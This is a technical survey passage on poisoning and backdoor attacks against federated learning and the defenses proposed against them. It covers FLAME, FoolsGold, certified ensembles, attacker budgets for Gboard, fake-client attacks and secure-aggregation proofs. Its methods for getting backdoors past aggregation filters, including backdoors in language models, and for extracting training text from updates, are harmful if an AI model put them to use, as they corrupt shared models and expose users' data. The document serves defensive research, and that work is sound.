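The case for FLAME rests on these experimental results, because the theory behind its noise is much weaker. Nguyen and colleagues define a model as free of backdoors if it is differentially private, which means that changing the training data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance. Useful guarantees have a small ε, but FLAME uses 3,705 for images and 395 for network traffic. Even a factor of e^395 permits practically any change, so the definition doesn't rule out any backdoor at these settings. They also prove that clustering and clipping reduce the noise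 required, but only for linear models.

### Tests of FLAME

The main tests used attacks from earlier papers with their original settings:

| Attack | Data | Backdoor success, averaging | With FLAME | Accuracy, averaging | With FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale | Device traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
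| Trigger split among clients | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Edge cases | CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Edge cases, projected gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

FLAME nearly eliminated every backdoor, but accuracy fell by 5 points in the edge-case test. Most of the models its filter rejected came from honest clients, with only 22 percent of rejected models on Reddit and 24 percent on CIFAR-10 being malicious. About 14 percent of the models it accepted on CIFAR-10 were malicious, so FLAME had to rely on clipping and noise to counter them.

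*Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023), which proposes a rival defense, reports somewhat less favorable results for FLAME. FLAME stopped the constrain-and-scale attack on the Reddit and digits datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the backdoor still succeeded about 7 percent of the time, or 12 percent when the attackers split the trigger. Dao and colleagues warn that the clustering is sensitive to settings such as the minimum group size, so different implementations may give different results.

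### Attacks on FLAME

FLAME fails once more than half the clients in a round are malicious, because the attackers then form the largest group and the server discards the honest clients' updates. This can happen in small rounds even when most clients overall are honest. If 30 percent of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, at least six will be malicious in about one round in 21. With 100 clients per round, a malicious majority would be extremely rare.

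A minority can instead join the honest group. Fenaux and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the honest updates and the server's rule. Their attack on FLAME trains the backdoor with the filter in mind, then mixes the malicious update with the average honest one:

α · (malicious update) + (1 − α) · (honest average)

The attackers seek the largest α that the filter will accept. On CIFAR-10, two malicious clients out of 20 achieved a backdoor success rate of 55.6 percent, and eight achieved 98.3 percent with accuracy still at 80.1 percent. Fenaux and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the design. The filter detects large angles, clipping limits long updates, and noise works best against a few attackers, so many attackers making small changes can get past all three.

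Nguyen and colleagues had also tested FLAME against adaptive attackers, who planted up to eight backdoors at once, varied their poisoned data or added noise to their models. FLAME kept backdoor success at zero against all of them with 40 percent of clients malicious. Those attackers didn't optimize their updates to get past the filter, which probably explains most of the difference in results.

Another dispute concerns 3DFed, an attack that Haoyang Li and colleagues published in 2023 with reported success rates of 96 to 99.9 percent against FLAME. In an extended version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues say that 3DFed addresses only the clipping step. They reran its published code at least 50 times per setting and conclude that FLAME repels it. Their results only partly support this. Backdoor success was below 1 percent on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10,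 it was 9.9 percent when the attack began late in training, but 53.9 percent at the starting point used in the 3DFed paper. On digits, it rose from 19 to 29 percent as the model was trained longer before the attack. The attack on backdoor-critical layers by Zhuang and colleagues also got past FLAME.

### FoolsGold, candidate lists and known honest clients

Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh introduced FoolsGold in 2018. It reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar to each other, on the theory that honest clients have different data while one attacker's fake clients share a goal. In Krum, by contrast, near-identical updates improve one another's scores.

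FoolsGold's success therefore depends on the data. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it completely stopped the constrain-and-scale attack on Reddit, where every user writes differently, but the backdoor succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and device traffic. A single attacker can also evade FoolsGold, which looks for clients that send similar updates. FoolsGold's designers suggested adding Krum for that case, but Fenaux and colleagues got past Krum with a 97.3 percent success rate using one malicious client out of 20, so they expect the combination to fail too. Several attackers could also make their updates look different by adding disturbances that cancel out, as in the RING attack.

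List-decodable learning handles a malicious majority by keeping several candidate updates or models instead of one. Suppose only 30 of 100 clients are honest. The attackers can form other groups of 30 that look just as plausible, but 100 clients can contain at most three separate groups of that size. The server can therefore keep three candidates, at least one of which comes from the honest group if its members are similar enough to recognize. The server then needs another way to pick the right one, such as a small clean dataset. Choosing among three candidates should take less data than training a model. However, heterogeneous data can split the honest clients into groups too small to make the list.

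EnCAgg, the 2026 defense by Zhang and colleagues, relies on a few clients that the server knows to be honest. The server reduces all the updates to two dimensions, the directions in which they vary most. It uses the distance between two known honest clients' updates to decide how close updates must be to count as neighbors, then looks for dense groups. Updates from honest clients with unusual data may fall outside the main group. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the group's edge, and the server clusters everything again so that isolated honest updates can join the group through these points. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the group.

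Zhang and colleagues designed EnCAgg for attackers who behave honestly in some rounds and maliciously in others. They report that it outperformed other defenses on digits, CIFAR-10 and news recommendation, whether the share of malicious clients was low or high. They assume that the attackers don't know the aggregation rule. An attacker who knew it could place an update just outside the honest group so that the artificial points connect it to the group. The server also needs to know the identities of at least two honest clients, which suits a group of hospitals better than anonymous phones.

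### Certified defenses

A defense that survives the known attacks may still fail against a better one, but a certified defense proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer on a particular input. Cao, Jia and Gong achieve this in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* by training many global models, each with a random subset of the clients, and taking a majority vote of their predictions.

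If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each model trains with ten clients, about 82 percent of the models have no malicious client. The attackers can control at most the other 18 percent of votes, and moving those votes from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by at most 37 percentage points. If 70 percent of models label an image "cat" and 20 percent "dog", the lead is 50 points and no attack by 20 clients can reverse it. If the vote is 60 to 30, the result is not guaranteed because the lead is only 30 points.

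The certificate doesn't depend on how the attackers construct their updates, and the server can train the individual models with any federated learning algorithm. But the certificate guarantees only that the ensemble's answer stays the same, and that answer can be wrong even without poisoning. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the answer is both correct and guaranteed to stay the same.

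Stronger certificates require smaller subsets of clients, which leave each model with less data and usually make it less accurate. With 50 clients per model instead of ten, nearly two-thirds of the models would include an attacker, and even a unanimous vote would not be safe. The server also has to train and run many models. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible groups of ten, too many to train a model for each, so the server uses a random sample and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

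CRFL, a certified defense against backdoors from 2021, trains a single model. The server clips the global model's parameters and adds noise in every round, then takes a vote among noisy copies of the finished model. If the attackers' changes to the training data are small enough, the noise makes the poisoned and clean models so hard to distinguish that the vote is guaranteed to be the same for both. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the model less accurate. The guarantee also depends on how much the attackers alter their data and scale their updates, whereas the ensemble's certificate depends only on how many clients they control.

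## How many phones an attacker would need in a deployed system

Most tests of robust aggregation rules assume the attacker controls between 5 and 40 percent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that no attacker could control that large a share of a large deployed system. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25 percent of them would take about 250 million phones. They conclude that federated learning on phones is highly robust in practice, even with plain averaging.

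They argue that an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take over the phones' operating systems, pay for access to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by breaking into a popular app. Buying 250 million phones at that price would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and Android's own device checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach a large share of the phones, but would probably also control the server and so would not need malicious clients.

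### Two practical attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by whether they alter updates or only data, whether they can see the model in training, and whether they adapt during training or poison once at the start. They rule out six of the eight resulting combinations. Anyone who can alter updates has broken into the phone and can see the model, which rules out the two combinations where an attacker alters updates without seeing it. Anyone who can see the model would choose the strongest attack, altering updates in every round, so three weaker combinations make little sense. An attacker who poisons only data and cannot see the model has nothing to adapt to, which rules out the sixth.

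Of the two remaining attackers, the data poisoner mislabels data before training and never sees the model. The model poisoner has broken into some phones and designs a new update whenever the server selects one of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the data poisoner can reach at most 0.1 percent of clients and the model poisoner at most 0.01 percent. In a system with a billion phones, those limits would be one million phones and 100,000 phones. The limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, including a 2020 Google workshop, not from measured attacks.

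### Accuracy under plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both attackers on three datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, which they divided among 34,000 clients. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, among 5,000. Their introduction gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% poison data | 0.01% poison the model |
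|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Most of these losses are small, but the ten-point loss on FEMNIST is more than the 3 to 7 points that Shejwalkar and colleagues call significant for a commercial service. Their results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 2 points from model poisoning and about 5 from data poisoning. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning is hard to interpret because 0.01 percent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

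The losses are not larger because the server rarely selects a malicious client. If it selects 50 clients a round for 1,500 rounds, it fills 75,000 places. When 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, they fill about 7.5 of those places over all of training. The FEMNIST experiment had 500 rounds of 50 clients, so the expected number was only 2.5.

Under plain averaging, however, a malicious client can ruin the model if the server selects it just once. The model poisoner in these tests multiplies a harmful update by a huge number, such as 10^20, and Shejwalkar and colleagues write that the model learns nothing more once the server has selected such a client. On FEMNIST, the server would first select one after about 200 rounds on average, and in only about 8 percent of training runs would it never select one.

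The accuracies look good anyway because they are the highest reached in any round, so they largely measure how much the model had learned before the first malicious client arrived. Cao and Gong (2022) similarly object in *MPAF* that a single hijacked client can ruin the final model if the server selects it near the end of training, and that a security claim has to cover this case even if it is unlikely. An operator would probably notice a ruined model and could restore an earlier copy, but the results still don't show that plain averaging is safe against a model poisoner.

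### Cheap defenses at realistic shares

The case is much stronger when the server uses a defense. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that accuracy fell by at most about one point at the shares of malicious clients they consider practical. Even with 1 percent of clients malicious, it fell by less than one point in most settings. The attacks included one of their own, which trains the model to make more errors and then rescales the update to get past the server's rule.

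They also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients poisoning the model. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while norm clipping lost less than 5 points. Norm clipping is still the most practical of the three for a large system, because the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of updates. With 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum would need about 12.5 million comparisons per round.

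Data poisoning was even weaker. In the main tests, each data poisoner had 20,000 to 50,000 mislabeled examples, while an average honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. When the poisoners had at most 100 times as much data as an honest client, the damage was negligible even if they made up 10 percent of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many examples a phone may train on. The app can enforce this limit on an attacker who corrupts only the data, because the app itself is unmodified.

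### A test with 342,477 users

Khan and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, training a small language model on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. The server used plain averaging and selected 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds. An attacker with 20 percent of the users did serious damage, but that would mean controlling more than 60,000 devices. Khan and colleagues report that smaller shares had no effect, though they put the limit at 5 percent (about 17,000 users) in one sentence and 2 percent (about 6,800 users) in another.

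This result reflects the choice of attack more than the robustness of averaging. When 2 percent of clients are malicious, an average round includes one of them, so the attacker can send about 1,500 malicious updates over the course of training. Khan and colleagues used the attack by Fang and colleagues, which computes updates meant to pass a robust rule. Against plain averaging, a cruder attacker could have ruined the model with just one update. This probably also explains why Shejwalkar and colleagues, who used enormous updates, found some damage at 0.01 percent.

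### How many phones train one Gboard model

A billion installations is the wrong number for an attack on a particular model. Google trains separate Gboard models for different languages and countries, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, estimate how many phones are available for each. Their figures make it possible to work out what 0.01 percent means in practice:

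| Next-word model | Estimated phones | 0.01% of phones | Rounds | Malicious appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 83 | 530 | about 340 |
| English, Britain | 2.38 million | 238 | 980 | about 640 |
| English, United States | 13 million | 1,300 | 2,800 | about 1,820 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 1,660 | 3,600 | about 2,340 |

The last column assumes that each round uses 6,500 phones, the minimum Google set, and that the server selects malicious phones as often as others. At $25 each, 83 phones cost about $2,100 and 1,660 cost about $41,500. A small criminal group could afford the phones, but the engineering would cost far more.

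Sampling also offers less protection when rounds are larger. If 0.01 percent of phones are malicious, a round of 50 phones has about a 0.5 percent chance of including at least one of them, while a round of 6,500 has about a 48 percent chance. But each phone has much less influence in a larger round if the server limits the length of each phone's update.

Gboard limits the size of each phone's update. By 2023, Google required all new Gboard language models to use differential privacy, which involves clipping updates to this limit and adding noise. Two years earlier, Shejwalkar and colleagues had written that deployed systems used only plain averaging. For the British English model, Xu and colleagues set the limit at 5, so one phone could move the average of 6,500 updates by at most 0.0008. The noise in each parameter had a standard deviation seven times that distance. Google introduced these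 measures for privacy, but they should also make it difficult for a small group of phones to lower the model's general accuracy.

The formal guarantee of differential privacy is weaker against a group of phones. Xu and colleagues measure privacy by a number, ρ, that limits how much one phone can affect the trained model. A smaller ρ means a stricter limit. The Portuguese model has a ρ of 1.86 for one phone, but ρ grows with the square of the group's size, so for 83 phones it would be about 12,800, which guarantees practically nothing. The group's attack might still fail, but there would be no formal guarantee that it will.

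In the published algorithms, each phone clips its own update before sending it, so someone who has taken over the phone can skip that step. A server with access to individual updates can clip them again, but secure aggregation, which Google used for two of these models, hides them. The timer that makes a phone wait, usually two to six days, before taking part again also runs on the phone.

### Backdoors may need fewer phones

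Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their experiments because untargeted attacks affect every user. An attacker who wants to change the model's output for only one phrase has a smaller task. The Reddit backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked about half the time when the attacker controlled 0.01 percent of clients, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning.

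Clipping would weaken that attack. The rare-input backdoors of Wang and colleagues survived clipping, but a typical round had only 10 to 30 clients. One malicious client among Gboard's 6,500 phones has a few hundred times less weight, and the noise would obscure part of its contribution. So these experiments don't show that a few dozen phones could plant a backdoor in Gboard, but the results for untargeted attacks don't rule it out.

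### Fake clients

Hijacking a phone may also be unnecessary. Cao and Gong point out that an attacker can use free emulator software to run many imitation Android phones on one computer. The attacker has full control of these fake clients and doesn't have to hide from a real phone's security software. The fake clients have no real users' data, but the server still sends them the global model.

That is all the MPAF attack needs. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

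Δ = λ·(w′ − w)

where λ is a large number, by default a million. Each round therefore pulls the global model toward the same useless model. Under plain averaging, adding one fake client for every 100 genuine ones reduced accuracy to random guessing. Under the trimmed mean, one fake client for every ten genuine ones lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32 percent, while simpler attacks with fake clients lowered it by at most 4 percent.

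Clipping helped only partly. On clothing photos, the trimmed mean reached 85 percent accuracy with no attack and no clipping, but 68 percent under attack with the best clipping limit. Stricter limits did worse because they also shortened honest updates too much. The attack worked about as well when the server selected 1 percent of clients per round as when it selected all of them, because sampling reduces the number of fake clients in a round but not their share.

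In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared the cost of fake and hijacked clients. They assumed that an attacker can rent a device in a botnet for $1 and that one device in 100 has the target app and real data. A fake client then costs $1 and a hijacked one $100. They also proposed a hybrid attack, in which the attacker hijacks a few clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to design updates for many fake clients.

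They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 genuine clients. The server used the coordinate-wise median, and 20 percent of all clients were malicious:

| Hijacked clients | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, so one hijacked client and 249 fake ones did nearly as much damage as 200 hijacked clients. That one client's data included a single airplane photo and no images for three of the ten classes. Norm clipping reduced the difference between the attacks. With 10 percent of clients malicious and a strict clipping limit, accuracy was 52.5 percent under the fake-client attack and 41.7 percent under the hijacked-client attack.

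An attacker would need about 208,000 fake phones to make up 20 percent of the clients for the Portuguese Gboard model, and the server would have to accept them. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system can keep fake clients out, and say that a company facing millions of them should fix its device checks before using federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that an attacker couldn't add large numbers of fake clients to Gboard or Apple's Siri. They consider social networks that already have many fake accounts, and apps built on third-party code, more vulnerable.

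The number of phones an attacker needs depends heavily on how well the operator can recognize real phones. If the operator's checks are reliable, the attacker has to pay for every phone and will probably remain a tiny minority of clients. The aggregation rule does not limit the attacker's share when those checks are missing.

### Hospitals and banks

A cross-silo system has too few clients to be protected in this way, so Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professional security protect it instead. An outsider would have to hack into a bank or hospital and keep access throughout training, while a dishonest member would risk a lawsuit or prosecution. They add that large data breaches have usually been brief and have involved stealing information, not altering systems.

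For these reasons they consider model poisoning impractical in cross-silo systems and did not test it. In their test with 50 institutions, data poisoning by the institutions' own customers or patients had a negligible effect even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions.

Those results don't apply to an institution that alters its own updates, and the argument for discounting that threat depends on dishonest members being caught. A contract deters a dishonest member only if the others can prove what it did, which is difficult when members' data differ. Some members also have a motive to cheat. Cao and Gong mention MELLODDY, a project in which large pharmaceutical companies train models together for drug discovery, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves describe competing banks as clients that do not trust one another.

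### Google's recent statements

Google's recent publications on its federated systems are mainly about protecting users from the operator. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a processor that can prove what program they are running. A phone can therefore check what the server will do with its data before sending anything, but this check does not show the server whether the phone is honest.

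The paper's threat model includes fake clients, but as a threat to privacy. A dishonest operator could combine one real user's data with data from many simulated users whose values are all zero, so that the total reveals the real user's data. Eichner and colleagues want each user's privacy to hold even if every other user is fake. That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't keep fake users from damaging a model.

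Later announcements have the same emphasis. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) promises transparency about how Google handles users' data. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) presents synthetic data as a way to improve Gboard's models while preserving privacy. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) announces a secure aggregation method in which each device sends its data in a single message. The method protects the data even if the trusted hardware fails, but the announcement doesn't discuss devices that send false data. Google may have defenses against such devices that it prefers not to publish.

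The published attack on Gboard's federated learning is also about privacy. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed how to recover the words and even sentences a person typed, and found that adding noise on the phone did not prevent it. None of these works describes a poisoning attack on a system in use, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened, since an operator may not notice a small loss of accuracy or a backdoor on a rare phrase.

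## Checking updates that the server is not allowed to see

Krum, FLTrust and FLAME need to inspect individual updates. But an update can reveal the client's training data, so many systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. This hides malicious updates as well as honest ones. Several newer designs let the server check an update without reading it.

### What an update reveals

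Many language models have a separate row of parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and training on a text produces nonzero gradients only in the rows for the tokens it contains. Anyone who sees the update can therefore list those tokens. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a server can recover whole batches of text exactly. The method stops working once the number of tokens in a batch reaches about the length of the vector that represents each token, which is 768 in one small model. Sending smaller updates doesn't solve the problem. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Guler, 2026) shows that private data can also be recovered from LoRA updates, which cover only two small matrices added to a frozen layer.

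These attacks don't require the server to break the protocol. *TIGER* (2026) notes that a malicious server can learn more by altering the model it sends, though clients may notice. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) recommends that clients compare short fingerprints of the models they received, which lets them detect an altered model sent to only some of them.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but their sum can also leak training data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a client can recover other clients' sentences from it. The attacker compares the global models before and after a round to get the average update, then subtracts its own contribution. It assembles candidate sentences from the tokens that appear in the remainder and checks whether each candidate's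 gradient is present there. It then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the others easier to find, and searches again.

In a test with four clients holding 32 short film-review sentences each, the first pass found 51 of the 128 sentences and further passes raised the total to 100, none of them false. The attack works best on one family of language models and recovers almost nothing when the average covers too much text, so a round with thousands of phones is probably safer than one with a few hospitals. The paper's headline figure is 100 percent precision, but for long sentences, with a limit of 96 tokens, a third of those the attack reported were wrong. Clipping did not affect the attack, but every level of random noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried stopped it completely.

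*SRATTA* (2023) describes a related attack on small groups of institutions. The attack recovers individual records from aggregated models and groups them by client.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

In the usual form of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a random number. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. In the notation of this report, client i sends

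y_i = Δ_i + (masks shared with later clients) − (masks shared with earlier clients)

for each parameter, using arithmetic that wraps around at some large number. Suppose it wraps around at 100. Clients 1, 2 and 3 have updates of 2, 5 and −1. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 37, clients 1 and 3 share 81, and clients 2 and 3 share 60:

| Client | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
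| 1 | 2 | 2 + 37 + 81 = 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 − 37 + 60 = 28 | 28 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 − 81 − 60 = −142 | 58 |

The three numbers add up to 106, which wraps around to 6, the correct sum. If client 3 were malicious and used an update of 41, it would send 0 instead of 58, and the sum would be 48. Both 58 and 0 look random to the server.

If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) describes the standard remedy. Each client splits the seeds that generate its masks into shares and gives one to each of the other clients. A large enough group of clients can rebuild the seeds, while a smaller group learns nothing. Each client also adds a private mask, which keeps its update hidden if it arrives after the server has declared the client missing and rebuilt its pairwise masks. The server may recover the pairwise masks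 of a missing client or the private mask of a client that stayed, but never both for the same client.

Some defenses still work because they use only the sum of the clients' updates or the finished model. The server can add noise to the sum, or train several models on different groups of clients and combine their predictions by vote.

### RoFL's proofs of length

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, keep secure aggregation but require each client to prove that its hidden update is within a size limit. The client first commits to its update. A commitment is like a sealed envelope, in that nobody else can read the number inside and the client can no longer change it. For a single parameter with change Δ and mask r, the commitment is

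g^Δ · h^r

where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which exponents are very hard to recover. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the product of all the clients' commitments is a commitment to the sum of their updates. The server learns only the sum of the masks, removes it, and finds the remaining exponent by a search, which is feasible because the sum of the updates is a small number.

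Each client also sends g^r, which lets the server check that the masks in the commitments add up to the total it used. Without this check, a malicious client could commit to an acceptable update but distort the sum by using the wrong mask.

A range proof then shows that the committed number lies between two limits. For example, a client can prove that a number is between 0 and 255 by proving that the number can be written with eight binary digits, without revealing any of them. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a system that combines the range proofs for all parameters into one. For 262,144 parameters of eight bits each, the combined proof is only about 1.5 kilobytes.

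Limiting the Euclidean length of an update takes more work. The client also commits to the square of each change, and proves that the squares are correct and add up to less than the square of the limit. It must also prove that each change is small, because squares can wrap around. In the example where numbers wrap around at 100, a change of 10 would have a square of 0.

The proofs require a lot of computation and communication. For an update with 262,144 parameters, a client needed 157 seconds on a fast computer, or 514 on a slower one, to prove the update's length, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each client. Each client had to send 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection, mostly because it sends separate commitments for each parameter.

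If the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can save time by checking a random selection. It chooses the parameters after the clients have committed to their updates, so they can't adjust the updates to pass. If at least 0.5 percent of a malicious update's parameters exceed the limit, checking about 3,700 of them would miss the violation only once in 100 million times. Checking a random selection cut the proof time on the fast computer from 154 to 9 seconds. But a client that puts an enormous value in a single parameter would escape this check about 98.6 percent of the time. Lycklama and colleagues consider an attack on so few parameters very difficult. Bell and colleagues, criticizing another system with random checks, argue that a large change to one or a few parameters can corrupt a model.

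The two sides also disagree about what happens after a failed check. Lycklama and colleagues write that RoFL's server discards an update with an invalid proof. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, object that RoFL needs every client's masks to recover the sum, so one bad update forces the server to abandon the round. A malicious client could then block training by cheating repeatedly. At a minimum, RoFL has to restart with other clients when the masks don't add up.

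### Short updates can still be malicious

Lycklama and colleagues tested how well a length limit protects a model, using handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and CIFAR-10 with 40. One malicious client took part in every round. Limits of 1 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 stopped backdoors on common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

The server can also base the limit on the median length of the updates, as FLAME does. Here the server asks clients for the lengths and sets the limit at 1.5 times the median. Clients don't have to prove these lengths, because the median remains reliable when only a minority lie. The reported lengths reveal a little about each update.

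The same limit did not stop backdoors on rare inputs. Backdoor accuracy reached 50 percent after about 75 rounds for unusual handwritten sevens and 500 rounds for Southwest planes, but stayed below 10 percent for common inputs. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, so the backdoor worked much better. This helps explain why Dao and colleagues found that clipping barely affected repeated attacks with a pixel pattern.

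A valid proof shows only that an update is short, not that the client trained on real data or trained at all. With the length limit in place, poisoned data achieved at least 60 percent of the backdoor accuracy of forged updates on common inputs, so the proof removes much of the advantage of forging an update but leaves data poisoning possible. Lycklama and colleagues still consider the limit worthwhile, because an attacker in a large phone network can easily take part in one round but would need a great many phones to take part in every round.

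### Cheaper proofs in ACORN

ACORN checks similar limits with much less traffic than RoFL. It packs several parameters into one masked number and commits to the whole update in a single 256-bit value. For 262,144 parameters and 1,000 clients, each client sends about 1.03 megabytes, compared with 0.7 without protection and more than 51 with RoFL.

Bell and colleagues repeated RoFL's four training tasks. The table shows how many times longer a round takes, and how much more data clients send, than with secure aggregation alone. The limit applies to each parameter separately:

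| Task | Parameters | RoFL, time | RoFL, random checks, time | ACORN, time | RoFL, traffic | ACORN, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 58× | 9× | 5.5× | 24× | 1.05× |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 137× | 21× | 21× | 25× | 1.02× |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 273,000 | 104× | 6× | 4.6× | 24× | 1.01× |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 6× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 25× | 1.01× |

The times are only roughly comparable, since the RoFL figures cover the whole round and the ACORN figures cover only the client's work. The proofs' relative overhead is smallest for the Shakespeare model because that model takes so long to train. The client's calculations took about three times as long on a phone as on a laptop.

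The version in the table, ACORN-detect, stops the round when it finds a cheating client, while ACORN-robust removes the cheater and continues. In ACORN-robust, both clients in a pair commit to the mask they share, so the server can detect that at least one of them is cheating if the commitments differ. This requires more rounds of messages, and traffic rises to 1.35 megabytes per client if 5 percent of clients are malicious and 14 megabytes if a third are. ACORN-robust's privacy proof also assumes that the server follows the protocol, whereas ACORN-detect can tolerate a malicious server.

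### Distances and tests on secret shares

RoFL and ACORN check each update separately, but Krum has to compare updates with one another. In BREA, which So and colleagues propose, each client gives every other client one secret share of its update, and the clients use these shares to compute the distances between updates without seeing the updates themselves.

For example, one client hides an update of 5 in the line 5 + 2x, and another hides an update of 2 in the line 2 + 3x. Three helpers receive the values of both lines at x = 1, 2 and 3. No helper can work out either update from one point on a line, but each can subtract its two values and square the result:

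| Helper | Share of 5 | Share of 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| x = 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The server receives 4, 1 and 0, finds the parabola through these points and reads its value at x = 0, which is 9, the squared distance between 5 and 2. The real system uses arithmetic that wraps around, so the shares look random. The server runs Multi-Krum on the distances to select updates. The clients then add up their shares of the selected updates so that the server can recover only the sum.

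BREA requires

n ≥ 2f + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

where m is the number of updates Multi-Krum selects, D the number of clients that may drop out and T the number that may pool their shares to spy on others. With 20 malicious clients, ten dropouts and 20 clients pooling shares, the system needs at least 91 clients. Its convergence proof also assumes that all clients have similar data, and the attacks that get small shifts past Multi-Krum should still work when it runs on hidden updates.

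The server learns the distance between every pair of updates, which secure aggregation alone would not reveal. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) reduces traffic by dividing updates into pieces, but it still reveals the distances between whole updates.

In EIFFeL, each client splits its update and a proof of the update's validity into shares for the other clients, who check the proof together. Some clients may lie about their part of the check, but an error-correcting code lets the server recover the correct result as long as fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. The server can then leave out invalid updates and continue with the rest.

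The test can be any formula that applies to one update at a time, so it can resemble FLTrust's check but not Krum's, which compares clients' updates with each other. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried a length limit, the distance from an update that the server computes on public data, and the angle to the previous global update. The server also has to choose a test that honest clients pass. An honest client with unusual data might fail, and the server is less likely to notice the mistake when it can't see the updates.

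EIFFeL was 18.5 times faster than BREA with 250 clients, but sharing whole updates requires a lot of traffic. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, each client sent and received 132 megabytes to check an update of only 10,000 numbers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compressed the updates of larger models by random projection, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7 points. Bell and colleagues estimate that EIFFeL would require 240 gigabytes per client for 262,144 parameters and 1,000 clients, so it suits small groups and small models.

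### Two servers or secure hardware

Clients can avoid most of this work by sending shares of their updates to two servers that don't collude. In the example that wraps around at 100, a client with an update of 5 could send 62 to one server and 43 to the other. Each number alone is random, but their sum is 105, which wraps around to 5. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) uses such shares to run Multi-Krum. With a third server, the servers can also keep the distances between updates secret from one another.

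A second operator is hard to find. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that it would have to be independent of the first and do as much computing, which makes sense only if both want the model. They consider it unrealistic for Meta and Google to train a model together on their users' data. Lycklama and colleagues report from conversations with companies that even bringing in an outside nonprofit has been difficult. A group of hospitals may find it easier, since two members could each run a server.

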